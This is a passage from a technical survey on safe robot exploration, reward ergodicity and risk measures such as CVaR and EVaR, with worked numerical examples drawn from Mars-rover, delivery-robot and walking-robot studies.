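which gives v = 0.6. Without the penalty, v would be 1, the same mistake as with the ramp. With it, the estimated probability of failure is 0.4, twice the true value of 0.2. A user who asks for a level of 0.7 would therefore rule out a move that is safe enough. Moldovan and Abbeel confirm that the penalty is twice as large as it needs to be in this grid.

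### A simulated rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm in a simulation based on real maps of Mars. A rover there could drive about 20 metres before new instructions arrive from Earth, so it has to judge for itself which slopes it can climb back up. The simulated terrain was 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre, divided into 5,000 squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. It began with a rough height map from orbit and measured nearby heights more accurately as it drove. Each run lasted 15,000 steps.

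| Exploration | Information gained | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Unconstrained | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The information gained is the reduction in the height map's entropy, which measures the map's uncertainty. The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even at level 0.98, the constrained rover gained 2.4 times as much information as the unconstrained one, so in this case safety did not reduce exploration. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at level 0.98.

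The safety constraint increased the share of squares the robot explored in randomly generated grids too. But the Mars results cover one piece of terrain and give a single value for each level, so they do not show how often a rover at level 0.70 would get stuck. Planning was also slow. At level 0.98, 15,000 steps took about 24 hours of computation on a grid of only 5,000 states.

### SafeMDP

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) reduce the computation by working out whether a state is safe separately from how to reach it and return. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, extends SafeOpt from searching controller settings to searching states, which the robot has to travel between. Each state has a safety value that must stay above a threshold.

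SafeMDP adds a state to the set that the robot may visit only if the state is safe by SafeOpt's rule, the robot can reach it from the set in one action, and the robot can get back to the set through safe states. Flat ground at the foot of a ledge is safe and reachable for a rover, but the rover has to stay on the ledge until it can certify a route back up. Within the set, SafeMDP sends the rover along the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state that might enlarge the set.

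The method needs a finite number of states and an initial safe set in which the robot can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the safety value has a known Lipschitz constant and a known bound on its RKHS norm, and that the measurement noise is bounded. Most importantly, it assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known. Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety for whole policies because they had to deal with random outcomes and uncertain dynamics. Without these difficulties, a path that works once always works, so it makes sense to label individual states.

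Under these assumptions, Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the robot never visits an unsafe state and explores everything that any algorithm could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level, this probability covers the whole search.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a smaller area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into 1-metre squares. SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that checked slopes but not the way back soon left the rover without a safe path to its next target. Another version checked only the way back, using a model of the dynamics based on flat terrain. It therefore appeared possible to return from every square, and the rover drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

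The theorem does not cover this experiment. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β, which sets the width of the safety intervals, at 2, but the theorem's formula gives a β above 200,000 for 525 measurements and a 5 percent failure probability. They also left the Lipschitz constant out of the safety check and tuned the Gaussian process until exploration was safe and satisfactory. An operator could not tune it this way on a planet where the robot cannot recover from its first mistake.

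### Learning to reset

Both methods work with finite lists of states. For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two neural network policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy then tries to return the robot and its surroundings to the starting state. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the algorithm treats the state as irreversible and requests a hard reset, in which a person restores the scene.

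The reset policy also acts as a check on the forward policy. While learning to reset, the algorithm trains a function Q(s, a) that predicts how much reset reward will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Q estimates the probability that the robot can get back. When Q falls below a threshold, the algorithm cancels the proposed action and the reset policy takes over. Q serves the same purpose as v(s) in Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, but Q is a network's prediction rather than a proven lower bound.

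Because such predictions are unreliable in unfamiliar states, Eysenbach and colleagues trained up to 50 versions of Q with different random starting values. In most experiments they used 20 and cancelled an action if any prediction fell below the threshold. With only one version, a simulated arm failed to learn to push a puck and still needed many hard resets.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. The simulated arm eventually pushed the puck as well as one trained in the usual way, with half as many hard resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and also learned to run better, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom before being reset.

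These results come from simulation, where a fall does no damage, and the method does not guarantee safety. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Learned resets therefore fall under Level I in Brunke and colleagues' classification.

### Practice without human resets

Later researchers used learned resets on real robots, or chose tasks that undo one another. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes several of these projects. In 2021, Gupta and colleagues trained a robot hand for more than 60 hours without a human reset, using tasks that set up one another. With PAINT, a method from 2022, a robot learns to recognise irreversible states and signals for help only when it needs it. *RoboClaw* (2026) pairs each forward policy with a learned reset policy, as Eysenbach and colleagues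 did.

In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm practised eight tasks alone. The tasks formed four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a vision-language model picked a task that was possible from the current scene, favouring tasks the robot often failed. The average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent over five training runs.

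In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and needed human help 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. Its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 cases it had dropped an object in an awkward position, in 7 it could not separate objects, and in 2 an object was out of its reach. If interventions were independent, the robot would complete ten attempts without help only about half the time. That is good enough for a supervised laboratory but far below the safety levels that Moldovan and Abbeel consider, even though the tasks were chosen to be reversible.

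Robots can also learn to recover from more kinds of failure. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy for repairs such as standing up a fallen mahjong tile. An AI agent looks for failures and remedies in a simulated copy of the workspace, because searching with the real robot could damage objects. On four real tasks, the recovery policies raised average success from 77.5 to 87.5 percent. On one task, the share of attempts in which a person took over fell from 87.5 percent to zero over four rounds of training. But each round had only seven or eight attempts, so the true final rate could still be substantial.

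A fall is the obvious irreversible state for a humanoid. In *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a small humanoid walks on a treadmill while a robot arm holds it by elastic ropes, detects falls and lifts it up again. With 20 minutes of real-world training, the humanoid doubled its walking speed. It also learned from scratch, in 15 minutes, to swing from the ropes. However, the humanoid weighs just 3.4 kilograms. The arm also makes a fall reversible only within its reach, so a fall outside the laboratory may still be irreversible.

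A robot may therefore need few human resets for several reasons. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot can need fewer resets and still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections, and recommends that researchers record these too.

Telrandhe and Sharma had a cheap home-built arm practise moving a cube into a tray and back. They compared a rule that kept retrying with one that called a person after two failures in a row. Over 51 minutes of practice, calling for help saved no robot time. Attempts to place the cube succeeded 8 out of 13 times immediately after a failed attempt, and 28 out of 47 times overall. Repeated failure was therefore poor evidence of an irreversible state on this arm, although the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. This matters for the rule in *Leave no Trace*, which treats a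 run of failed resets as a sign that no reset is possible.

### What getting home leaves out

Whether a robot can return to an earlier state depends on what engineers include in that state. If they leave out wear, the robot can return to its dock every day until a gear breaks, but if they include it, the robot can never return exactly, because every movement wears its joints a little. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm turned its joints through about 7,700 degrees for each success under the better rule, and a person had to re-seat part of its wrist between sessions. A practical definition would accept a return to any of a range of states, such as "at the dock with wear below a set limit", which requires a way to measure wear. Telrandhe and Sharma use joint movement as a substitute but have not yet checked it against motor current or temperature.

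Batteries create a similar problem. The definition of δ-safety sets no time limit on the robot's return, so a drone with 10 minutes of charge and a 15-minute flight home would pass if its model ignored the battery. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version in which the robot must return within a fixed number of steps. Engineers can also add the charge to the state, which makes an empty battery away from the charger an absorbing state. But with 100 levels of charge, the 5,000 squares of the Mars experiment would become 500,000 states.

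Damage to the surroundings is harder to handle because some permanent changes are the purpose of the job. A delivery robot that had to restore everything to its original state would have to take the parcel back. If the state included only the robot's position, the robot could break a window and still return to its original state. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their method treats every hard reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, which would require someone to list the kinds of damage in advance.

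A wrong model makes the calculation unreliable, because δ is a probability under the robot's belief. Suppose the robot in the grid world wrongly rules out the one height that would block its way back. The penalty is then zero and the calculated probability of return is 1, so the robot moves east even if the user demands certainty, and discovers the mistake only after it has gone down. The rover whose model treated Mars as flat failed for the same reason.

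Returnability also does not ensure that nobody is hurt. A delivery robot satisfies the definition if it knocks down a pedestrian and drives on to its base, but not if it stops to avoid the pedestrian and then cannot move again. Adding the injury to the state would solve this only if the home state also required that nobody is injured, which amounts to a separate constraint.

Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows a safety constraint, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined set of safe states. Turchetta and colleagues conclude from their experiments that neither a safety constraint nor returnability is enough alone. To protect people near a robot, the safety constraint would have to use something the robot can measure before it does harm, such as its speed or its distance from them.

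## Does a good average protect a single robot?

A robot that can always get home may still spend much of its operating time stuck, because returnability does not limit that time. Engineers usually estimate the time spent stuck by averaging over many test runs or many robots. Reward ergodicity, the second sense of ergodicity, means that this average also describes one robot over a long time.

### When one robot represents the fleet

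Under a fixed policy, the robot's states form a Markov chain, with a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′. One more step leaves its stationary distribution d unchanged:

d(s′) = Σₛ d(s) P(s, s′)

The earlier theorem on reward ergodicity requires an ergodic chain, in which the robot can reach every state from every other and is not locked into a fixed cycle. The unichain condition is weaker. It allows states that the robot eventually leaves for good, such as those in a start-up routine, as long as the robot always ends up circulating in the same group of states. A unichain has exactly one stationary distribution.

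Baumann and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a unichain without a fixed cycle is enough for reward ergodicity in the weaker sense, from any starting state. For either kind of chain, the fleet's average and the single robot's average turn out to be the same number,

ρ = Σ d(s) P(s, s′) g(s, s′)

where g is the reward for moving from s to s′ and the sum covers all pairs of states. The fleet's average settles at ρ because the influence of the starting states fades. The single robot's average does so because the robot visits each state in proportion to d.

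Suppose a working robot gets stuck with probability 0.001 per step, and a stuck robot frees itself with probability 0.01 per step. In the stationary distribution, as many robots get stuck as get free at each step, so the stuck share q satisfies 0.001(1 − q) = 0.01q, which gives q of about 9 percent. In the long run, about 9 percent of the fleet is stuck at any moment, and each robot is stuck about 9 percent of the time. An engineer can therefore estimate the fleet's stuck share from one long run of a single robot. This works only if the robots are alike, since a robot whose wheels grip less has different probabilities of getting stuck and getting free.

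### Slow recovery

The theorems describe an infinitely long run. Slow recovery makes a finite run less informative, because a robot that is stuck now will probably still be stuck at the next step. For this robot, 100,000 steps give only as precise an estimate of the share of time it spends stuck as about 550 independent snapshots would. The estimate of 9 percent would typically be off by about 1.2 percentage points.

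| Chance of recovery per step | Average time stuck (steps) | Long-run share of time stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 0 | endless | 100% |

In every row, a working robot has a 37 percent chance of completing a 1,000-step test without getting stuck. If it doesn't get stuck, the test cannot show whether it would have recovered quickly or not at all.

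The last row still describes a unichain, because the robot always ends up in the same state. The unichain theorem therefore applies, but it shows only that the fleet and the single robot both end with the reward for being stuck. Baumann and colleagues correctly list absorbing states among the cases that break ergodicity in the strict sense. On the tenth trip, a fleet of delivery robots on the short route still earns about 81 points per robot, while any one robot's average over infinitely many trips is 0. The rewards are still ergodic in the weaker sense, so an engineer can't infer safety from reward ergodicity alone and also has to know which states the robot settles in.

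### The delivery robot's two routes

A successful trip earns the delivery robot 90 points by the short route and 80 by the long one. The 1 percent chance of destruction lowers the short route's average for the first trip only to 89.1, because this figure leaves out the later deliveries that a wrecked robot will never make. Over n trips, the short route's expected total is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

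and the long route's is 80n. After 22 trips the short route is still slightly ahead, with 1,767 points to 1,760. The long route overtakes it at trip 23, with 1,840 to 1,839, and after 100 trips it leads by 8,000 to 5,649. However long the robot works, the short route's expected total never exceeds 8,910.

The average per trip is therefore misleading here, but the expected total over enough trips is not. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find the long route if its horizon is long enough. With a discount factor γ per trip, the long route has the higher expected total only if γ is above about 0.92. At γ = 0.9, the expected total is 817 for the short route and 800 for the long one. At γ = 0.95, the totals are 1,497 and 1,600. The discount factor, which engineers often treat as a technical setting, in this case determines whether the robot drives through the crowd.

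Choosing a route by its expected total is also more cautious than a typical robot's experience would suggest. After 23 trips, about 81 percent of robots on the short route have earned more than they would have on the long one, and more than half are still ahead after 76 trips. The expected total becomes higher on the long route much sooner because it includes the large losses of the few robots wrecked early.

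### When the expected total misleads too

The expected total is a poor guide when gains and losses compound. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a player starts with 100 points and stakes a fraction F of the current total on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 percent of the stake and tails removes 40 percent. The expected total grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per toss, so staking everything on each toss maximises it for any number of tosses.

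But a player who always stakes everything will almost certainly be ruined. One head and one tail multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After two tosses, the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36, which average 110.25 although only one is above the starting 100. After 1,000 tosses, the expected total is about 10²³ points, while a player with 500 heads and 500 tails has about 10⁻²¹. A tiny fraction of players, all extremely lucky, account for nearly all of the average.

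For a single player, what matters in the long run is the growth over one head and one tail:

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²

The total grows fastest at F = 0.25, by 1.25 percent per pair of tosses, and shrinks when F is above 0.5.

Baumann and colleagues trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to choose the stake. They then ran each trained policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses:

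| Reward used in training | Median final total | Mean final total |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the total | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of the total | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned transformation of the total | 17,517 | 956,884 |

With the ordinary reward, the median player lost almost everything. When the researchers ran that policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare big winners. PPO had found a policy with a high expected total, as its objective required, even though the policy ruined most players. The exact figures vary between training runs, and agents trained on the logarithm sometimes learned to bet nothing.

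Some algorithms maximise the long-run average reward per step instead of a total. This would solve the delivery problem, where the long-run average is 0 for the short route and 80 for the long one. Baumann and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that it does not solve the coin game, because these algorithms still take the expected value before they let the number of steps grow without limit.

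The coin game comes from economics, and a robot's rewards rarely compound as they do in the game. The closest physical equivalent may be damage that makes further damage more likely, such as a scratched gear that wears faster. For a robot whose main danger is a single wreck, a longer horizon is a simpler remedy than the methods researchers have devised for the game.

### Optimising growth

The logarithm works in the coin game because it turns multiplication into addition. At a given stake, heads adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the total and tails subtracts another fixed amount, however large the total is. The changes are therefore ergodic, so maximising their expected value also maximises one player's long-run growth.

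If nobody knows how the rewards arise, the algorithm has to learn a suitable transformation h from data. Baumann and colleagues use

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

where v(u) is the variance of the next change when the total is u. The algorithm approximates v by fitting a smooth curve to the squared changes in a recorded run. In the coin game with everything staked, the next change has a standard deviation of 0.45u. The integral of 1/(0.45u) is a multiple of the logarithm, so the formula recovers the right answer.

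The learned transformation was also tested on two simulated control tasks, with five runs per method and a change to the machine between training and testing. It helped slightly when the pole that a cart had to balance was made twice as long. When one link of an arm was lengthened by half, the arm trained with the transformation still reached its target, while the arm trained without it scored close to the minimum. But the method needs a complete run before each policy update. The transformation also depends only on the total reward so far, and in more complex tasks it may need to depend on the robot's state as well.

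Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, add the growth rate to the objective directly:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted total + λ × growth rate

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. For rewards that compound randomly, they prove that the long-run growth rate is

Σᵢ dᵢ (μᵢ − σᵢ²/2)

where dᵢ is the share of time in state i, μᵢ the average growth there, and σᵢ its volatility. The last term is the price of variability, which the expected total ignores. In the coin game with everything staked, μ is 0.05 and σ is 0.45, so the formula gives −0.051 per toss. The true value is −0.053, because the formula assumes continuous change.

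For unknown rewards, the method replaces the growth rate with a rough estimate. It sums N successive rewards, takes the Nth root of the absolute value, and restores the sign. With N = 2, a steady sum of 50 scores about 7.1, while sums that alternate between 0 and 100 score 5 on average, so the estimate favours steady gains. With losses, a steady sum of −50 scores about −7.1 and sums that alternate between 0 and −100 score −5 on average, so the estimate favours an occasional large loss over regular small ones, which is worrying if accidents appear as negative rewards.

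In simulations of a lunar lander and of the pole on a cart, the method had a higher median score than the standard version of the same algorithm for most values of λ. The theory behind it assumes that the robot can reach any state from any other, so it does not cover a robot that can be wrecked.

Baumann and colleagues also describe a method by Verbruggen and colleagues that changes the training instead of the reward. The agent makes the same choice many times within one training episode, and its score compounds. Suppose it can either keep its score or take a gamble that multiplies the score by 0.6 with probability p and by 1.5 otherwise. The gamble increases the expected score until p reaches 56 percent, but it improves long-run growth only until p reaches 44 percent. Agents trained on single choices stop gambling near 56 percent, while those trained on repeated choices stop near 44 percent.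 Repetition seems to help partly because the agent rarely sees long lucky streaks in training.

Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these remedies only in fairly simple environments. None of the reported tests used a physical robot.

### Walking robots fall eventually

Better objectives do not remove absorbing states, and for some robots no policy can avoid them forever. On ground whose slope varies at random, a walking robot will eventually meet a step it cannot manage. Every policy therefore has the same long-run average, that of a fallen robot, even though one may keep the robot walking for a minute and another for a year.

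Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, borrow a term from physics for such behaviour. A metastable system stays near one pattern for a long time but is certain to leave it eventually. They measure it by the mean time to failure, counted in steps. If mᵢ is the mean number of steps from state i until the robot falls, then

mᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ mⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and the sum leaves out the fallen state. The robot takes one step and then, unless it has fallen, has the remaining time of its new state ahead of it. These are ordinary linear equations, which a computer can solve if the number of states is moderate.

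One simple model of walking is a wheel with eight spokes and no rim, rolling down a slope that averages 8 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The influence of the wheel's starting speed roughly halves with every step, while its mean time to failure is about 640,000 steps. For most of its life, the wheel therefore behaves almost as if it were ergodic. Its speeds follow a metastable distribution, which is the share of time it spends at each speed given that it has not yet failed.

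About 63 percent of robots fall before the mean time to failure, because once a robot has settled, its chance of falling is nearly the same at every step. For a 99 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps, the mean has to be about 100,000 steps.

Byl and Tedrake also computed a controller that maximises the mean time to failure of a simulated two-legged walker with a motor at the hip and a push-off from the toe. When the height of successive footholds varied with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a controller given only this statistic averaged 76 steps before falling. A controller also given the height of the next foothold averaged 12,000, but such a walker would still have about an 8 percent chance of falling within 1,000 steps.

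The mean time to failure applies only to the terrain in the model. For an unpowered walker on a downhill slope, doubling the standard deviation of the slope from 0.5 to 1 degree reduced the mean time to failure from 180,000 steps to at most 390 (the paper also gives a figure of about 20). The calculation also needs a grid of states, as the Lyapunov check does. Knowing one more foothold in advance would have made the grid 19 times larger, so Byl and Tedrake did not compute that case for random terrain. They suggest that reinforcement learning could estimate the mean time to failure for larger systems, perhaps even on a real robot without a model.

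### Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning

Ergodicity can also be a design goal. Learning algorithms work best with independent samples, but a robot's successive states are similar because it cannot jump from place to place. A common remedy is to make its actions more random. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey, 2023) shows that random actions do not guarantee varied states, since some movements may be much harder to produce than others.

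Their method rewards variety in the states themselves. It maximises the expected sum of

r(x, u) + (α/2) log det C(x)

where r is the ordinary reward for action u in state x. The matrix C(x) measures how widely the state spreads in each direction shortly after x, and the temperature α sets the weight of this term. The determinant collapses if the spread in any one direction is close to zero. A spread of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another has a determinant of 0.01, while a spread of 0.5 in both has 0.25. The robot therefore gains most by exploring the directions it has neglected.

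Berrueta and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for a robot with no task makes it move like a diffusing particle, and that this motion is ergodic, so one long run has the same statistics as many separate ones. They use this to show that if some algorithm can learn a task efficiently from many runs, a single run without resets will eventually reach the same near-optimal performance. The theorem assumes that such an algorithm exists, and it doesn't bound how long the single run will take.

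In simulation, Berrueta and colleagues first used a point mass that had to reach a goal, and made sideways movement progressively harder. Two leading algorithms eventually failed, while maximum diffusion learning still succeeded. On a three-link swimmer, it performed almost identically across ten random starts. One of the competing algorithms was the same program without the diffusion term, and its results varied widely, which is good evidence that the term made the difference. However, the temperature, α, needed tuning. Raising it from 1 to 100 improved the swimmer's score, but above 100 the swimmer explored at the expense of its task, which the researchers explain also breaks ergodicity.

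The swimmer also learned well in a single run without resets. A simulated four-legged "ant" could flip onto its back and not get up, which violates the theorem's assumption of ergodicity. Maximum diffusion learning still beat the other algorithms on the ant, but its results varied more from run to run.

The method makes the robot explore evenly where it can return from every state, but it does not give the robot a way back from states that lack one. It could make an accident more likely, since the bonus for spreading out applies to an unfamiliar staircase as well as to an unfamiliar room. Berrueta and colleagues note that safety methods could in principle prevent irreversible moves, and they left such methods out to show what happens without them. A physical robot would need such a method, for example a δ-safety constraint.

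### Wear, drift and other agents

The theorems on reward ergodicity assume that the transition probabilities stay the same, but no physical robot's probabilities do so for long. If wear doubles the chance of getting stuck from 0.001 to 0.002 per step, the long-run share of time stuck rises from 9 to 17 percent. An average over the robot's whole history would then overstate the share before the wear and understate it afterwards.

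The engineer can restore fixed probabilities by including wear in the state, but this changes which average the theorem describes. If wear only increases, the long-run average is that of a worn-out robot. If regular maintenance returns the robot to a nearly new condition, the average covers the whole cycle of wear and repair, including the time in the workshop.

Other agents cause a similar problem because they adapt. Pedestrians who learn that a delivery robot always stops for them may step in front of it more often, making its later delays worse than its early records suggest. Baumann and colleagues give the example of several robots learning at the same time, each of which changes the others' environment when it updates its policy. They add that even a stable environment can seem to change if it is too complex for the robot to model. A learning robot also changes its own policy, so the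 theorems apply to it only after its engineers freeze that policy.

The usual response is to rely on recent data. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) extends the long-run view from averages to measures such as CVaR. It argues that a robot with an indefinite working life must be able to assess its risk from a finite stretch of observations and keep revising the result. In 10,000 steps, the robot in the earlier example gets stuck about nine times on average. If wear raised the chance of getting stuck by half, it would get stuck about 13 times, a difference that could easily be due to luck. A longer record would reveal the change more reliably, but it would also contain more data from before the wear began, so the length of the record has to be a compromise.

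## Which measure of bad outcomes should a robot minimise?

Even when an average correctly describes one robot's long-run record, it does not distinguish a rare crash from a frequent short delay if both add the same amount to it. A designer who considers the crash worse can minimise a different risk measure, which can reverse the ranking of two controllers.

Suppose controller A completes 99 out of 100 runs, each with a cost of 1, and crashes in the other, with a cost of 100. Controller B drives more slowly and always has a cost of 3. Below, J is the cost of a run and α is the tail fraction, so α = 0.05 refers to the worst 5 percent of runs.

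### Six measures

The expected cost E[J] is the average over all runs. For A it is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so a designer who minimises it chooses A.

Mean plus variance adds a charge for unpredictability:

E[J] + w Var(J)

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean and w is a weight. A's variance is about 97. With w = 1, A scores 99.0 and B, whose cost never varies, scores 3. If w is below about 0.0104, A has the lower score again.

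The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that at most a share α of runs exceed:

VaR_α(J) = min { z : Pr(J > z) ≤ α }

Only 1 percent of A's runs cost more than 1, so its 5 percent VaR is 1, while B's is 3. Limiting the VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, since VaR_α(J) ≤ z holds exactly when Pr(J > z) ≤ α. With a limit of 2, A satisfies a 5 percent chance constraint and B does not. A would still satisfy it if the crash cost a million, because the constraint depends only on how often runs exceed the limit. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events but not for costs that cover a range. The cost of a collision covers a range, since a collision may leave a scratch or kill someone.

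CVaR averages the VaR over all tail fractions up to α:

CVaR_α(J) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(J) dτ

A's worst 5 percent of runs consist of the 1 percent that crash and another 4 percent with a cost of 1. Its 5 percent CVaR is therefore (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = 20.8, compared with 3 for B.

The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) also describes CVaR more intuitively as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. This is correct for costs that vary continuously, but every run of A costs at least the VaR of 1, so here it would average all the runs and give 1.99. Averaging only the costs above the VaR would give 100. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains that the calculation has to include only enough of the runs that cost exactly the VaR to fill the tail.

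CVaR is never lower than VaR, so a limit on CVaR also enforces the chance constraint. For the half-metre rule, where c = 0.5 − distance, a 5 percent CVaR of at most 0 means that the robot stays at least half a metre away with probability at least 0.95, and that the distance averages at least half a metre over the worst 5 percent of cases.

Entropic risk uses an exponential to give high costs more weight, then a logarithm to turn the result back into a cost:

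(1/θ) ln E[exp(θJ)]

The parameter θ > 0 expresses how strongly the designer wants to avoid high costs. For small θ the result is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, and as θ grows it approaches the worst possible cost. A scores 2.68 at θ = 0.01 and 54.0 at θ = 0.1, while B scores 3 at any θ.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) combines the exponential with a tail fraction. It starts from Chernoff's inequality, which states that Pr(J > z) ≤ E[exp(θJ)]/exp(θz) for every positive θ. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for z gives a cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α. EVaR is the lowest such cost over all θ:

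EVaR_α(J) = min over θ > 0 of (1/θ) ln(E[exp(θJ)]/α)

It is never lower than CVaR, and for A it is much higher.

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.99 | 3 | A |
| Mean plus variance, w = 1 | 99.0 | 3 | B |
| 5 percent VaR | 1 | 3 | A |
| 5 percent CVaR | 20.8 | 3 | B |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | 2.68 | 3 | A |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 54.0 | 3 | B |
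| 5 percent EVaR | 77.0 | 3 | B |
| Worst case | 100 | 3 | B |

The measures give such different results because A's costs are far from normally distributed. For normally distributed costs, the 5 percent VaR and CVaR are the mean plus 1.64 and 2.06 standard deviations, respectively. With such costs, both measures would rank controllers with the same mean in the same order as the variance.

Papers use different conventions for tail measures. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use 0.95 for the worst 5 percent. *Risk-Averse Receding Horizon Motion Planning for Obstacle Avoidance using Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) writes the tail fraction as 1 − α, so a larger α means more caution. *RASR* (2022) measures rewards instead of costs, which makes EVaR the lowest of the three tail measures rather than the highest. Confusing these conventions can change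 the decision. If an engineer enters 0.95 into a program that takes a tail fraction, the program averages the worst 95 percent of A's runs, returns 2.04 and ranks A ahead of B.

### Six axioms for a robot

Majumdar and Pavone ask which properties a risk measure needs before a robot can sensibly rely on it. They assume that costs are in money and imagine a Robot Certification Agency, which demands a deposit before a robot may operate. The deposit has to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs, and its size ρ(J) is the robot's risk. They propose six axioms for it:

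| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If J ≤ J′ in every outcome, then ρ(J) ≤ ρ(J′) | A car that costs less than another in both sun and rain should not need a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(J + c) = ρ(J) + c for a fixed cost c | A charging fee of 5 on every run adds exactly 5 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(bJ) = bρ(J) for b ≥ 0 | Counting in cents instead of euros multiplies the deposit by 100 |
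| Subadditivity | ρ(J + J′) ≤ ρ(J) + ρ(J′) | Two robots together are no riskier than the same two apart, since one may do well when the other fails |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(J + J′) = ρ(J) + ρ(J′) if J and J′ rise and fall together | Two robots that always fail on the same icy days cannot make up for each other |
| Law invariance | ρ(J) = ρ(J′) if J and J′ have the same distribution | Two routes with the same chances of the same costs need the same deposit |

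Measures that satisfy the first four axioms are called coherent. The idea comes from finance and has influenced practice there. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms. So does any weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions,

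ρ(J) = ∫ CVaR_α(J) ν(dα)

where the weights ν add up to 1, and no other measure does. Majumdar and Pavone call this class distortion risk metrics and recommend it for robots. A designer could, for example, give half the weight to the expected cost (which is CVaR with α = 1) and half to the 5 percent CVaR. Controller A would then score 11.4. EVaR is coherent and law-invariant, but it can violate comonotone additivity, so it falls outside the class.

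Mean plus variance violates monotonicity, which is a serious fault. Suppose a run has a cost of 0 or −10 with equal probability, where a negative cost is a gain. This run is never worse than one whose cost is always 0. But its mean is −5 and its variance is 25, so with w = 1 its score is 20, while the other run's score is 0. A robot minimising this score would therefore reject a chance of a gain that carries no risk of loss.

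The same thing happens without gains. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, four disturbances are equally likely. One controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more than the second, yet it scores 3.75 against 3.44. Using the standard deviation in place of the variance does not solve the problem, as Sarykalin and colleagues point out. In the example with the free gain, the mean plus two standard deviations is 5, still worse than 0. (Majumdar and Pavone's table credits mean plus variance with law invariance alone, but it is also translation invariant, because adding a constant does not change the variance.)

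VaR violates only subadditivity. Suppose six robots use controller A, each with an independent 1 percent chance of crashing. Each has a 5 percent VaR of 1, so six separate deposits total 6. The chance that at least one robot crashes is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9 percent. This is above 5 percent, so the VaR of their total cost is 105. An operator who checked each robot separately would conclude that the fleet needed almost no reserve. With CVaR, six separate deposits total 124.8, which is more than the roughly 108 needed for the fleet as a whole.

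### Objections to the axioms

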